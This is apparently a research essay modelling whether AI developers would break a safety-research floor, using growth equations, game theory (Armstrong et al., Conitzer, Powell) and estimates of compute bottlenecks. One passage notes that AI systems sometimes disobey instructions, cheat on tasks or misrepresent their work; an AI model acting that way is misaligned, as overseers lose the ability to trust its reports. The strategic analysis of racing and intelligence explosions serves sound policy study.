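Suppose Alder breaks the floor for a month and then complies with it again. From then on, both companies follow the same equation, with Alder slightly ahead. What happens to its lead?

Write v(A) for the speed of progress at software level A. Ord gives the time needed to climb from level A₁ to level A₂ as

t = ∫ dA / v(A), taken from A₁ to A₂

The time it takes to get from A₁ to A₂ depends only on those two levels, so it is the same for Alder and Birch. If Birch passes A₁ six days after Alder, it also passes A₂ six days after Alder, so Alder's calendar lead stays fixed however fast progress becomes.

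The capability gap, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of Alder's software to Birch's, can still change. Its rate of change is Alder's growth rate minus Birch's. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), and Alder always has the higher A. If φ+λ is greater than 1, a higher A means faster growth, so the gap widens. If φ+λ is less than 1, Alder grows more slowly and the gap shrinks. If it is exactly 1, the gap stays the same.

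The table begins with one company six days ahead of the other and software improving tenfold a year. It ends when both companies' software is a hundred times better than at the start.

| | φ+λ = 1.5 | φ+λ = 1 | φ+λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until software is 100 times better | 9 months | 2 years | almost 8 years |
| Calendar lead at the end | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Capability gap at the start | 4% | 4% | 4% |
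| Capability gap at the end | about 46% | 4% | 0.4% |

In the first column, one month of cheating gives Alder an advantage that grows more than tenfold without any further cheating. With a fixed human staff and φ below 1, this advantage would shrink.

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Once research is fully automated, the gap widens only if φ+λ is above 1. Before then, it can widen for a while even if φ+λ is below 1, because Alder reaches each new stage of automation a few days before Birch, so its growth rate rises first.

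Chan and colleagues give an example that uses the average of published estimates for three fields of AI research. With that average, the growth rate of software rises by about 31 percent each time software doubles. If the doubling time starts at four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. A six-day lead would put a developer's software about 3 percent ahead at the start of that period and more than a third ahead at the end.

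Their average λ is 1.4, though, which is above the standard equation's maximum of 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same returns to research lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Because the returns are close to 1 on the available evidence, the true time could be much longer, or the gap could shrink.

The calendar lead stays fixed only if both companies have the same resources at the same level of software. If both keep buying chips, Birch will have more chips at each level than Alder had, so it will advance faster and the lead will shrink. If the extra resources double the speed of research each year, the calendar lead halves each year. The result for the capability gap still holds, because the extra resources speed up both companies by the same factor on any given date.

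Copying would reduce the lead and the gap together, and a six-day lead would be especially vulnerable to it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a rival could wipe out much of a lead overnight by stealing a model, copying the leader's methods or training its own model on the leader's outputs. The argument is about China and the United States, but it applies at least as well to companies whose staff socialize with each other and move between employers.

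### Does safety work slow capabilities down?

If some of the safety work makes models more useful or prevents expensive failures, the estimates so far overstate the loss to capabilities, because they treat all diverted labor as lost. If a fraction u of the diverted labor's value comes back to capabilities research, the developer keeps 1 − s(1−u) of its effective labor. With a 20 percent floor, λ = 1 and u = 0.5, the loss falls from six days a month to three.

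The case for a high u has become stronger. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace could match or beat a sprint. But a 20 percent floor takes about 73 days a year, so its safety research would have to prevent 73 days of delays each year to make up for this, which seems a lot to expect. If it prevented 30, the developer would still lose about three and a half days a month. Parrack also has in mind slower research overall, which could prevent failures that extra safety research would miss.

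Safety work could pay off more when AI does most of the research. AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note, and people have to step in. Better methods for making AI honest would leave people less to check. One developer in the Amdahl table has automated 95 percent of its work, and each automated task still takes 10 percent of its original time. If safety research cut that share to 5 percent, research would go about 49 percent faster. Even after diverting a fifth of its labor, the developer would be about 19 percent faster than before.

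However, a developer that understands its own interests already funds the safety projects most useful to it, without needing a floor. A floor forces it to add projects that it expected to be worth less, so u should be lower for those extra projects than for safety research as a whole. This argument is weaker if companies misjudge the risks, and OpenAI's lost weeks suggest that at least one did.

The rules can also lower u. Larsen and Dean's strict definition of safety research excludes many of the projects with the largest side benefits. A looser definition would make the floor less burdensome but easier to cheat on.

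Even a high u may not reduce the gain from breaking the floor by much, because the reduction depends on who benefits from the safety work. If Birch publishes a better way to supervise AI researchers, Alder can use it even after closing its own safety team. But if Alder's safety work prevents a failure in its own next training run, Alder loses that protection when it moves the labor back to capabilities.

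## When does a larger gain become a stronger reason to defect?

A developer has a reason to break the floor when

g·T + V_D > V_K

Here g is the defecting developer's gain per day while the defection stays hidden, and T is the detection delay, the number of days until the other developers find out. V_D is the value of its position from that day on, and V_K is what that value would have been if it had complied. Both values account for the risk of catastrophe.

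A larger g doesn't always strengthen the reason to defect, because the other terms change too. Suppose Alder earns an extra $1 million a day by defecting, Birch finds out after 90 days, and the collapse of the floor then costs Alder $200 million. Alder is $110 million better off complying. If automation multiplies only the daily gain by ten, Alder is $700 million better off defecting. If it multiplies both the gain and the cost by ten, Alder is $1.1 billion better off complying. Automation strengthens the reason to defect only if it raises the total gain by more than it raises the loss.

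### What automation does to each term

Alder can gain six days a month under a 20 percent floor with or without automation, but automation widens the capability gap those days produce. So g rises with automation if customers or investors pay for the size of the gap.

V_D depends on whether Birch can undo the lead. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examined how regulating AI differs from regulating nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then argued that other countries can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a country that secretly starts an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the punishment by the time they discover it. A company is much more exposed to punishment than a state because its own government can fine it or shut it down. For a company, a lead that rivals can't undo is more likely to consist of customers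 they can't win back.

V_K rises as well, because safe and very capable AI would be worth a great deal to every developer, and a floor that reserves a fifth of research for safety produces far more safety research when AI has multiplied the workforce. Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident during development could harm everyone.

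The defector shares that danger. If defection adds a probability q of a catastrophe that wipes out Alder's future, Alder's expected loss is q times the value of that future. This loss grows with the stakes even if q stays the same. q may also rise, because developers near the automation threshold would be handing research to systems they had studied less.

### Detection delay

Alder's lead grows the longer it goes undetected. The table gives Alder's software as a multiple of Birch's when Birch finds out, assuming software improves tenfold a year today and λ is 1.

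| Detection delay | Calendar lead | Today's speed | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 days | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 3 months | 18 days | 1.12 | 1.76 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 36 days | 1.25 | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| 12 months | 72 days | 1.57 | 9.7 | 94 |

(The last figure requires software to improve tenfold every five weeks for a year, and it would probably hit a ceiling first.)

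To keep the gap below 10 percent, the other developers have to detect Alder's defection within about 76 days at today's research speed, 15 days at five times that speed and 8 days at ten times. Quarterly audits are nearly frequent enough at today's speed but would be far too infrequent at the higher speeds.

Birch is unlikely to notice Alder's defection by looking at its products, because a 4 percent advantage in software efficiency is much smaller than the ordinary differences between two companies' models. Detection therefore has to come from auditors or insiders. If auditors have only a week to decide, so that detection is faster, they will make more false accusations, and a false accusation can end the floor as easily as a true one.

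### Risk and benefit

The payoff table from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, which the game theorist Vincent Conitzer published in November 2026, helps show which changes matter. As before, a player that goes ahead with recursive self-improvement gains 1 and inflicts expected damage r on both players. Conitzer works through several values of r, first assuming that the damage adds up if both go ahead, then that it doesn't. The table gives Alder's payoff, then Birch's.

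| Damage r | Both hold back | Only Alder goes ahead | Both go ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adds up | 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | Going ahead is good for both |
| 3/4, adds up | 0, 0 | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2, adds up | 0, 0 | −0.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 | Holding back is always best |
| 3/2, doesn't add up | 0, 0 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | Stag hunt |

In the last row, the danger is either real for everyone or absent. If any such process would end in disaster, a second one makes nothing worse. Alder should then hold back if Birch does, but if Birch has already gone ahead, Alder faces the full danger anyway and may as well collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Conitzer prefers the example of two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would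 light candles if living there alone, but if one does, the other gains nothing by refraining. They could end up in the absurd situation where both light candles out of habit, if they used to light only tiny ones. AI companies are similarly used to racing with less dangerous systems.

Now let the benefit be b instead of 1, and let b grow with automation. If the damage adds up, each player does better by going ahead whenever b is greater than r, and both prefer mutual restraint to the race whenever 2r is greater than b. The outcome therefore depends only on the ratio r/b, and it stays the same if r doubles whenever b doubles. With r fixed at 0.75, restraint is the best choice for both players when b is 0.6. Raising b to 1 creates a prisoner's dilemma, and raising it to 2 makes both players prefer the race to mutual restraint.

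Conitzer suspects that damage adds up partially, rather than fully or not at all. The same algebra covers that case. The table gives the values of r/b that lead to each result.

| Damage if both go ahead | Both prefer the race | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |
| 1.5r | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
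| r | below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only for a fairly narrow range of r/b, and not at all if the damage from one developer's defection doesn't add to the damage from another's. For a safety effort floor, r is the extra danger from losing the diverted safety research, which may be much smaller than the danger from recursive self-improvement. A developer that thinks the research achieves little would estimate r/b as close to zero and see no reason to sign.

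### How far apart are the developers?

Whether six days matter depends partly on how close the rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means 90 days, the six days gained from one month of cheating are about 7 percent of that gap, and Alder would have to cheat undetected for 15 months to open or close it.

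Amodei calls the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run very substantial in a race this close. Breaking the floor for a month gains Alder at most six days, so a defector would need at least seven months to gain six weeks. But this comparison overstates the delay's effect, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the model behind that figure gives a slightly low estimate. By that measure, a month of breaking the floor could gain Alder more than twice as much time as Anthropic gave up, though with a λ of 0.3 the gain is only about two days.

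At today's speed, then, Alder would be risking the whole agreement for the small advantage it gains from a month of defection. Rivals could easily miss that advantage amid delayed launches and failed training runs.

A floor that covered only American companies would leave out Chinese developers. If those developers kept working at full speed, the floor's members would lose up to six days of their lead each month. At six days a month, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone in two and a half to five years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. As outsiders catch up, V_K falls, and a member might defect even if it trusted every other member.

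### A prize for being first

Suppose whoever first reaches the automation threshold wins a fixed prize. Alder and Birch start level, and luck decides who finishes first. If the difference between their finishing dates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 90 days, a six-day lead raises Alder's chance of winning from 50 to 52.7 percent.

The next table extends this to races where luck matters less. It also gives the largest extra risk of catastrophe that a purely selfish Alder would accept in return for six days, assuming a catastrophe would leave both companies with nothing.

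| Typical effect of luck | Alder's chance of winning | Extra risk accepted if losing is worth nothing | Extra risk accepted if losing is worth half as much as winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 52.7% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 57.9% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 days | 72.6% | 31% | 13% |

The temptation to defect grows as the race nears its end, because there is less time for luck to erase the lead. This would happen even if progress never sped up, but only when the companies are nearly level. If Birch is 90 days behind and luck can shift the gap by only ten days, gaining six days makes no difference to either company.

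A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals will accept still more risk. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it moves quickly and only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. For that company, an extra 2.7 percentage points in its chance of winning cuts the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point, which offsets some of the danger from dropping safety research. Alder and Birch can both reason this way, although they can't both be right that they are safer than the other.

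*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model of a race for such a prize. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others. The parameter e, for enmity, measures how much teams mind losing, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

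If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins with a safety level of

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With no lead, disaster is certain.

In this model, a larger gap makes the winner safer because a team well ahead can take precautions and stay ahead. This counts against the claim that compounding always makes matters worse, since the pressure on both teams eases if compounding widens an existing gap until the runner-up gives up. The dangerous period is when the teams are close, which is how Amodei describes the American companies.

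Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams with e = 1 have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither knows any team's capability, even its own, and 67 percent if both know everything. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting safety matters more relative to skill, the figures rise to 75 and 83 percent. Automation could narrow the range in this way if automated researchers replaced the human talent that now distinguishes one company from another. The risk from information complicates enforcement of a floor, because companies must reveal something to show that they comply. An auditor would do better to publish each company's safety share than its latest capabilities.

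*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the model so that a catastrophe can be worse than losing. Two states choose between pausing and racing toward AI far more capable than humans, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas give the thresholds below for two equally capable states. Each threshold is how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause.

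| | Loser gets 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | Loser gets nothing, higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 5.9 | 8.9 | 2.2 |

A winner-take-all prize doubles the fear needed to sustain a mutual pause. So does lower uncertainty, meaning that an advantage in capability or speed more strongly determines who wins. Automation near the threshold could bring both. These results apply to a full pause in a game played once. Keeping to a floor gives up much less speed, so it should take less fear to sustain.

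### A prize that grows with the gap

In most markets, a prize that grows with the capability gap seems more realistic than a fixed prize for being first. If the runner-up arrives six days after Alder, the value of that lead depends on what Alder can do with better AI in those six days.

With that kind of prize, faster progress directly increases the temptation to defect. At twenty times today's speed, a six-day lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead does now. Shulman and Armstrong expected such large gaps to matter most in military competition. They thought a country was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from technology one generation ahead of its rival's, but that a rival a few months behind in an intelligence explosion might be many generations behind.

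Four months of today's progress is also roughly the gap between some American developers, and none of them has used that lead to force the others out of the contest. A single month of defection would therefore probably not decide the contest, even at twenty times today's speed. At a hundred times today's speed, six days would contain 20 months of today's progress, and the case for a decisive lead would be much stronger.

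Companies' existing leads could do more damage to the agreement than cheating. Suppose Alder is 90 days ahead of Birch and both comply. At today's speed, Alder's software is about 1.76 times as good as Birch's. If the lead stays at 90 days once progress runs five times as fast, Alder's software will be 17 times as good. Birch can anticipate this, so it may prefer to break the floor now, while it still has a chance to catch up.

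In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyzed the same problem between states. War destroys things of value, so some peaceful division always exists that both sides prefer. Even so, a state that expects to become much weaker may attack, because its rival can't commit to honoring a generous deal once the rival is strong. Powell's argument holds even if neither side is misinformed.

A small example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Two states are dividing ten months of income, worth 10 a month. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, and war destroys a tenth of the income, so attacking is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. If its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent next month, the best peaceful offer is all of this month's income plus what its later strength can secure, or 10 + 0.2 × 81, about 26. That is less than 54, so it attacks. If its chance will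 fall only to 55 percent, the best offer is worth almost 55, which is more than it would get by attacking, so peace is possible.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in coups, prolonged civil wars and costly efforts to shield policies from political opponents, so it is less likely to be specific to war between states. The mechanism fits the automation threshold well, because relative capability could shift fastest then. But Powell's states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, whereas an American court could enforce a contract giving Birch access to Alder's models or a share of its profits. The argument is stronger for the United States and China, because no court could enforce such an agreement between them.

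### Cartels in a boom

Economists have studied a similar temptation in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner found that firms are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because a firm that cheats gains unusually large sales immediately and is punished later, when demand is more ordinary. Rotemberg and Saloner thought this fit the behavior of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s.

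Suppose two firms split a profit of 100 a month equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the other takes the whole 100 for a month, but the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. If the market has a 30 percent chance of disappearing each month, a firm can expect about 2.3 more months of business, so its future share is worth about 117. The firm normally complies, because cheating would gain it only 50 and lose it that 117. In a one-month boom with a profit of 300, it cheats because the gain rises to 150 while the expected loss is still 117.

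If the boom is permanent, the future share is worth 350 and the firm complies again. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* presents a model in which fast and slow growth alternate. When fast growth tends to persist, the cartel can sustain higher prices in booms, the reverse of the original result. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, likewise found that the gain from cheating is greatest in booms, but the firms in their model also consider whether demand will rise or fall.

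Accelerating AI progress looks more like the start of a long boom than a one-month spike. If developers expect the floor to last and the largest benefits to come later, growth gives them a reason to comply now. The temptation to defect should peak when the current gain is large relative to the gains that remain, such as when software is improving very fast but approaching its ceiling, or when one more month could decide who wins.

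Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel survives a boom by lowering its prices, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. In the example, it would aim for a profit of about 233 instead of 300. Developers could similarly relax the floor near the threshold. Cutting it from 20 to 5 percent reduces the maximum gain from six days a month to one and a half. This would preserve the agreement, but developers would lose the bulk of the safety research when they needed it most. The AI Futures Project proposes a scheduled increase in the floor, from about 5 percent to 25, which would raise the temptation to defect even without automation.

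### If everyone expects the floor to collapse

The prospect of future losses can deter developers from defecting only if they expect the floor to last. Suppose Alder and Birch play Conitzer's game once a month, with damage that adds up, and the floor ends for good once either defects. A defector gains b − r in the month before its rival responds, then loses 2r − b in every later month. The gain divided by the loss is the number of further months a developer must expect the floor to last for compliance to be the better choice. The table keeps r at 0.75.

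| Benefit b | Gain from one month | Loss in each later month | Further months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | No number is enough |

A three-month detection delay triples the number of months needed. At b = 1.5, neither developer still prefers the floor to an open race, so threatening to end the floor cannot deter defection.

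Suppose everyone knows that b will reach 1.5 in December. In November, Alder has no future cooperation to lose, so it defects. Birch knows this, so neither has future cooperation to protect in October either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the present. Game theorists call this backward induction. By this logic, a floor that everyone expects to fail at the automation threshold could fail years earlier, when breaking it would still gain only a few days.

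Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, doubts that Amodei would secretly abandon a safety commitment now, because the gain would be minor and Anthropic would lose people's trust. But Afterimage makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. This is one person's guess, but a floor would be at risk if its members thought the others might defect in those months.

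The floor unravels fully only if the developers know when the threshold will arrive, and nobody does. At b = 1, they can sustain the floor if each believes every month that it has at least a one in three chance of lasting another month. At b = 1.4, the minimum chance rises to about 87 percent. Uncertainty therefore protects the floor well at first but poorly near the threshold, when the gain is larger and the developers know better how long they have left.

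Unraveling also depends on the final month being a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back, even if the game is never played again. The floor could then survive a known end date if each developer trusted the other to respect the floor. Convincing evidence that the last stretch is dangerous for the company that wins could do more for the agreement than a larger fine.

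Developers could also agree in advance on what replaces the floor at the threshold, such as a cap on capabilities research, so that their agreement has no final month. They could also require a defector to give back its lead. If Alder is 18 days ahead when Birch finds out, Alder would have to stop capabilities research for about 22 days while Birch, still complying with the floor, caught up. This penalty removes the lasting benefit of cheating, however fast progress is. Alder has little reason to accept it voluntarily, so a government or court would probably have to impose it.

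Sharing the prize reduces the gain from defecting. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a commitment to Armstrong and colleagues' race under which the winner donates a share of any enormous profits to good causes. In the example with e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, suppose the winner gives away half, and firms value the donated money at 60 percent of what they would get from keeping it. The winner's safety level then rises from 30 to 48 percent. Bova and colleagues also found that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money, so rivals would be safer holding shares in each other before anyone reached the threshold.

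## Could a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the compounding?

A shortage could stop the compounding if research labor is a poor substitute for experiments. How soon the shortage would hold back a growing AI workforce depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments (σ), and the two main estimates of σ for AI research support opposite conclusions.

### Adding experiments to the growth equation

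Whitfill and Wu put both inputs into the growth equation. Research effort, F, takes the place of labor:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and

F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists use this constant-elasticity formula to model factories and whole economies, and in their models K stands for machines and buildings. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiment compute matters relative to labor. Doubling both inputs always doubles F, and the elasticity σ determines how F responds when only one input grows.

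In a lab with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments, σ = 0 means that each researcher needs exactly one experiment, so an eleventh researcher would have nothing to do. If σ is very large, researchers can replace experiments with enough thinking. The dividing line is σ = 1, where the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ). Each doubling of labor then raises research effort by the same percentage, however much labor the lab already has. When σ is below 1, each doubling raises it by a smaller percentage than the one before, and research effort approaches a ceiling.

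The table shows how many times research effort rises when labor grows and experiment compute stays the same. Both inputs have equal weight.

| Research labor | σ = 0.7 | σ = 5/6 (about 0.83) | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

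The ceiling follows from the formula. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows and only the compute term remains. Starting from one unit of each input, research effort can rise by a factor of at most

(1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With γ at one half, that is 2^(7/3), or about 5, when σ is 0.7, and 2^5, or 32, when σ is 5/6.

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the ceilings fall from 5 to 2.6 and from 32 to 7.6. With λ at 0.6, even a fivefold rise in effort makes progress only about 2.6 times as fast.

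### When can progress still explode?

Whitfill and Wu work out when growth becomes explosive, assuming that AI can replace every human researcher and that the developer's stock of chips is fixed. Under these assumptions, research labor grows in proportion to software efficiency.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | What happens to research effort as labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | It ends up growing as fast as labor |
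| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | It grows, but more slowly than labor |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | It stops at the ceiling |

If σ is above 1, labor can eventually substitute for the missing experiments, so the condition for compounding is the same as when labor is the only input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states that condition as r above 1.

At σ = 1, experiments keep a constant weight of γ in the formula. Doubling labor therefore multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−γ), which weakens the feedback from better software.

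If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and the developer in effect has a team of fixed size again. Growth can then keep accelerating only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. But if that were true, a fixed human team could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions describe long-run growth, but research effort can rise dramatically even when they aren't met. With equal weights, the 900-fold increase in research labor in Davidson and Houlden's simulation would raise research effort about 4.5 times if σ is 0.7 and about 10 times if σ is 5/6, though neither value meets the condition for an explosion.

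### Two estimates of σ

Nobody has measured σ by changing a lab's inputs and watching what happens. Whitfill and Wu instead inferred it from what developers bought as prices changed. Suppose chips halve in price while wages stay the same. If σ is 1, a developer that minimizes its costs buys twice as much compute per employee, and the split of its budget doesn't change. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much, so compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much, and the share falls. The formula implies a straight line whose slope is σ:

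ln(compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where those exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

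This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Labor would then be a very good substitute for experiment compute.

But a developer that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs:

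E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the real training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

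Both estimates come from the same history, in which developers spent more and more on compute relative to staff while chips became much cheaper relative to wages. If raw compute is what matters, developers bought far more of it as it became cheaper, as they would if it could easily replace labor. But training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If chips cost half as much and the largest run uses ten times the compute, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs five times as much. If experiments of that relative size are what matter, developers spent more on them even though each one had become more expensive, which suggests that developers couldn't do without them.

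Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

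They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the last row is different. With the recalculated prices, even the raw-compute estimate of σ drops below 1, to 0.89. Research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1. With equal weights, this one allows a more than 300-fold increase, so it might not matter for a long time. The standard error is also about 0.12, so σ could easily be 1.

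The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it is constant in their data and only headcount varies. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, at a given level of training compute, staff numbers barely responded to wages and chip prices, which is little evidence about whether labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot over time.

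The one-third figure looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one. If the error in the ratio were the same every year, it would change only the constant in the equation, without affecting the estimates of σ. But if developers shifted toward experiments as chips became cheaper, both estimates are probably too low.

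Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. In September 2026, their paper and one by Chan and colleagues still cited Whitfill and Wu's August 2025 paper as the evidence on this question.

### Epoch AI and Davidson

Before those estimates existed, Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck by analogy with other industries. Labor and equipment usually complement each other, and the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that with a σ that low, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes this argument and tries to answer it.

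Davidson wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from, but reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on how much AI labor can speed up research. At a σ of 0.7, no amount of AI labor could make research more than five or six times as fast. Davidson says economists' estimates of σ in other settings run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum speedup somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

One reply is that manufacturing studies are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, because they typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to equipment varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. In the first table, doubling labor raises research effort 1.38-fold at σ = 0.7 and 1.41-fold at σ = 1, a difference that would be very hard to detect. Increasing labor a thousandfold raises research effort 4.5-fold at σ = 0.7 and 32-fold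 at σ = 1.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks. But finding out which new methods work probably takes experiments too.

Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible in their own right. With unlimited talent, a lab could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimize all its code. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if a company's researchers were all as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which is above the ceiling at σ = 0.7 even though the scenario involves no superhuman ability or extra staff. A real company would gain less,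 because some of its researchers are already that good. Eight guesses are also weak evidence, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

The most important disagreement is over whether small experiments count. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic would answer that only near-frontier experiments count and that their number stays fixed. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, and that the skeptic's argument doesn't fit the past ten years. Over that time, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, but software progress hasn't slowed.

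That historical argument has gaps. Research staff grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments, although that would show that labor can partly replace experiments. Some of the measured software progress also depended on training ever larger models.

Small runs can also be misleading. When Epoch AI compared an older model design with a modern one, the modern design's advantage was about four times as large in the bigger run, so a lab that tested it only at the small size would have badly underestimated it. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve those methods. They consider the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed, and think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

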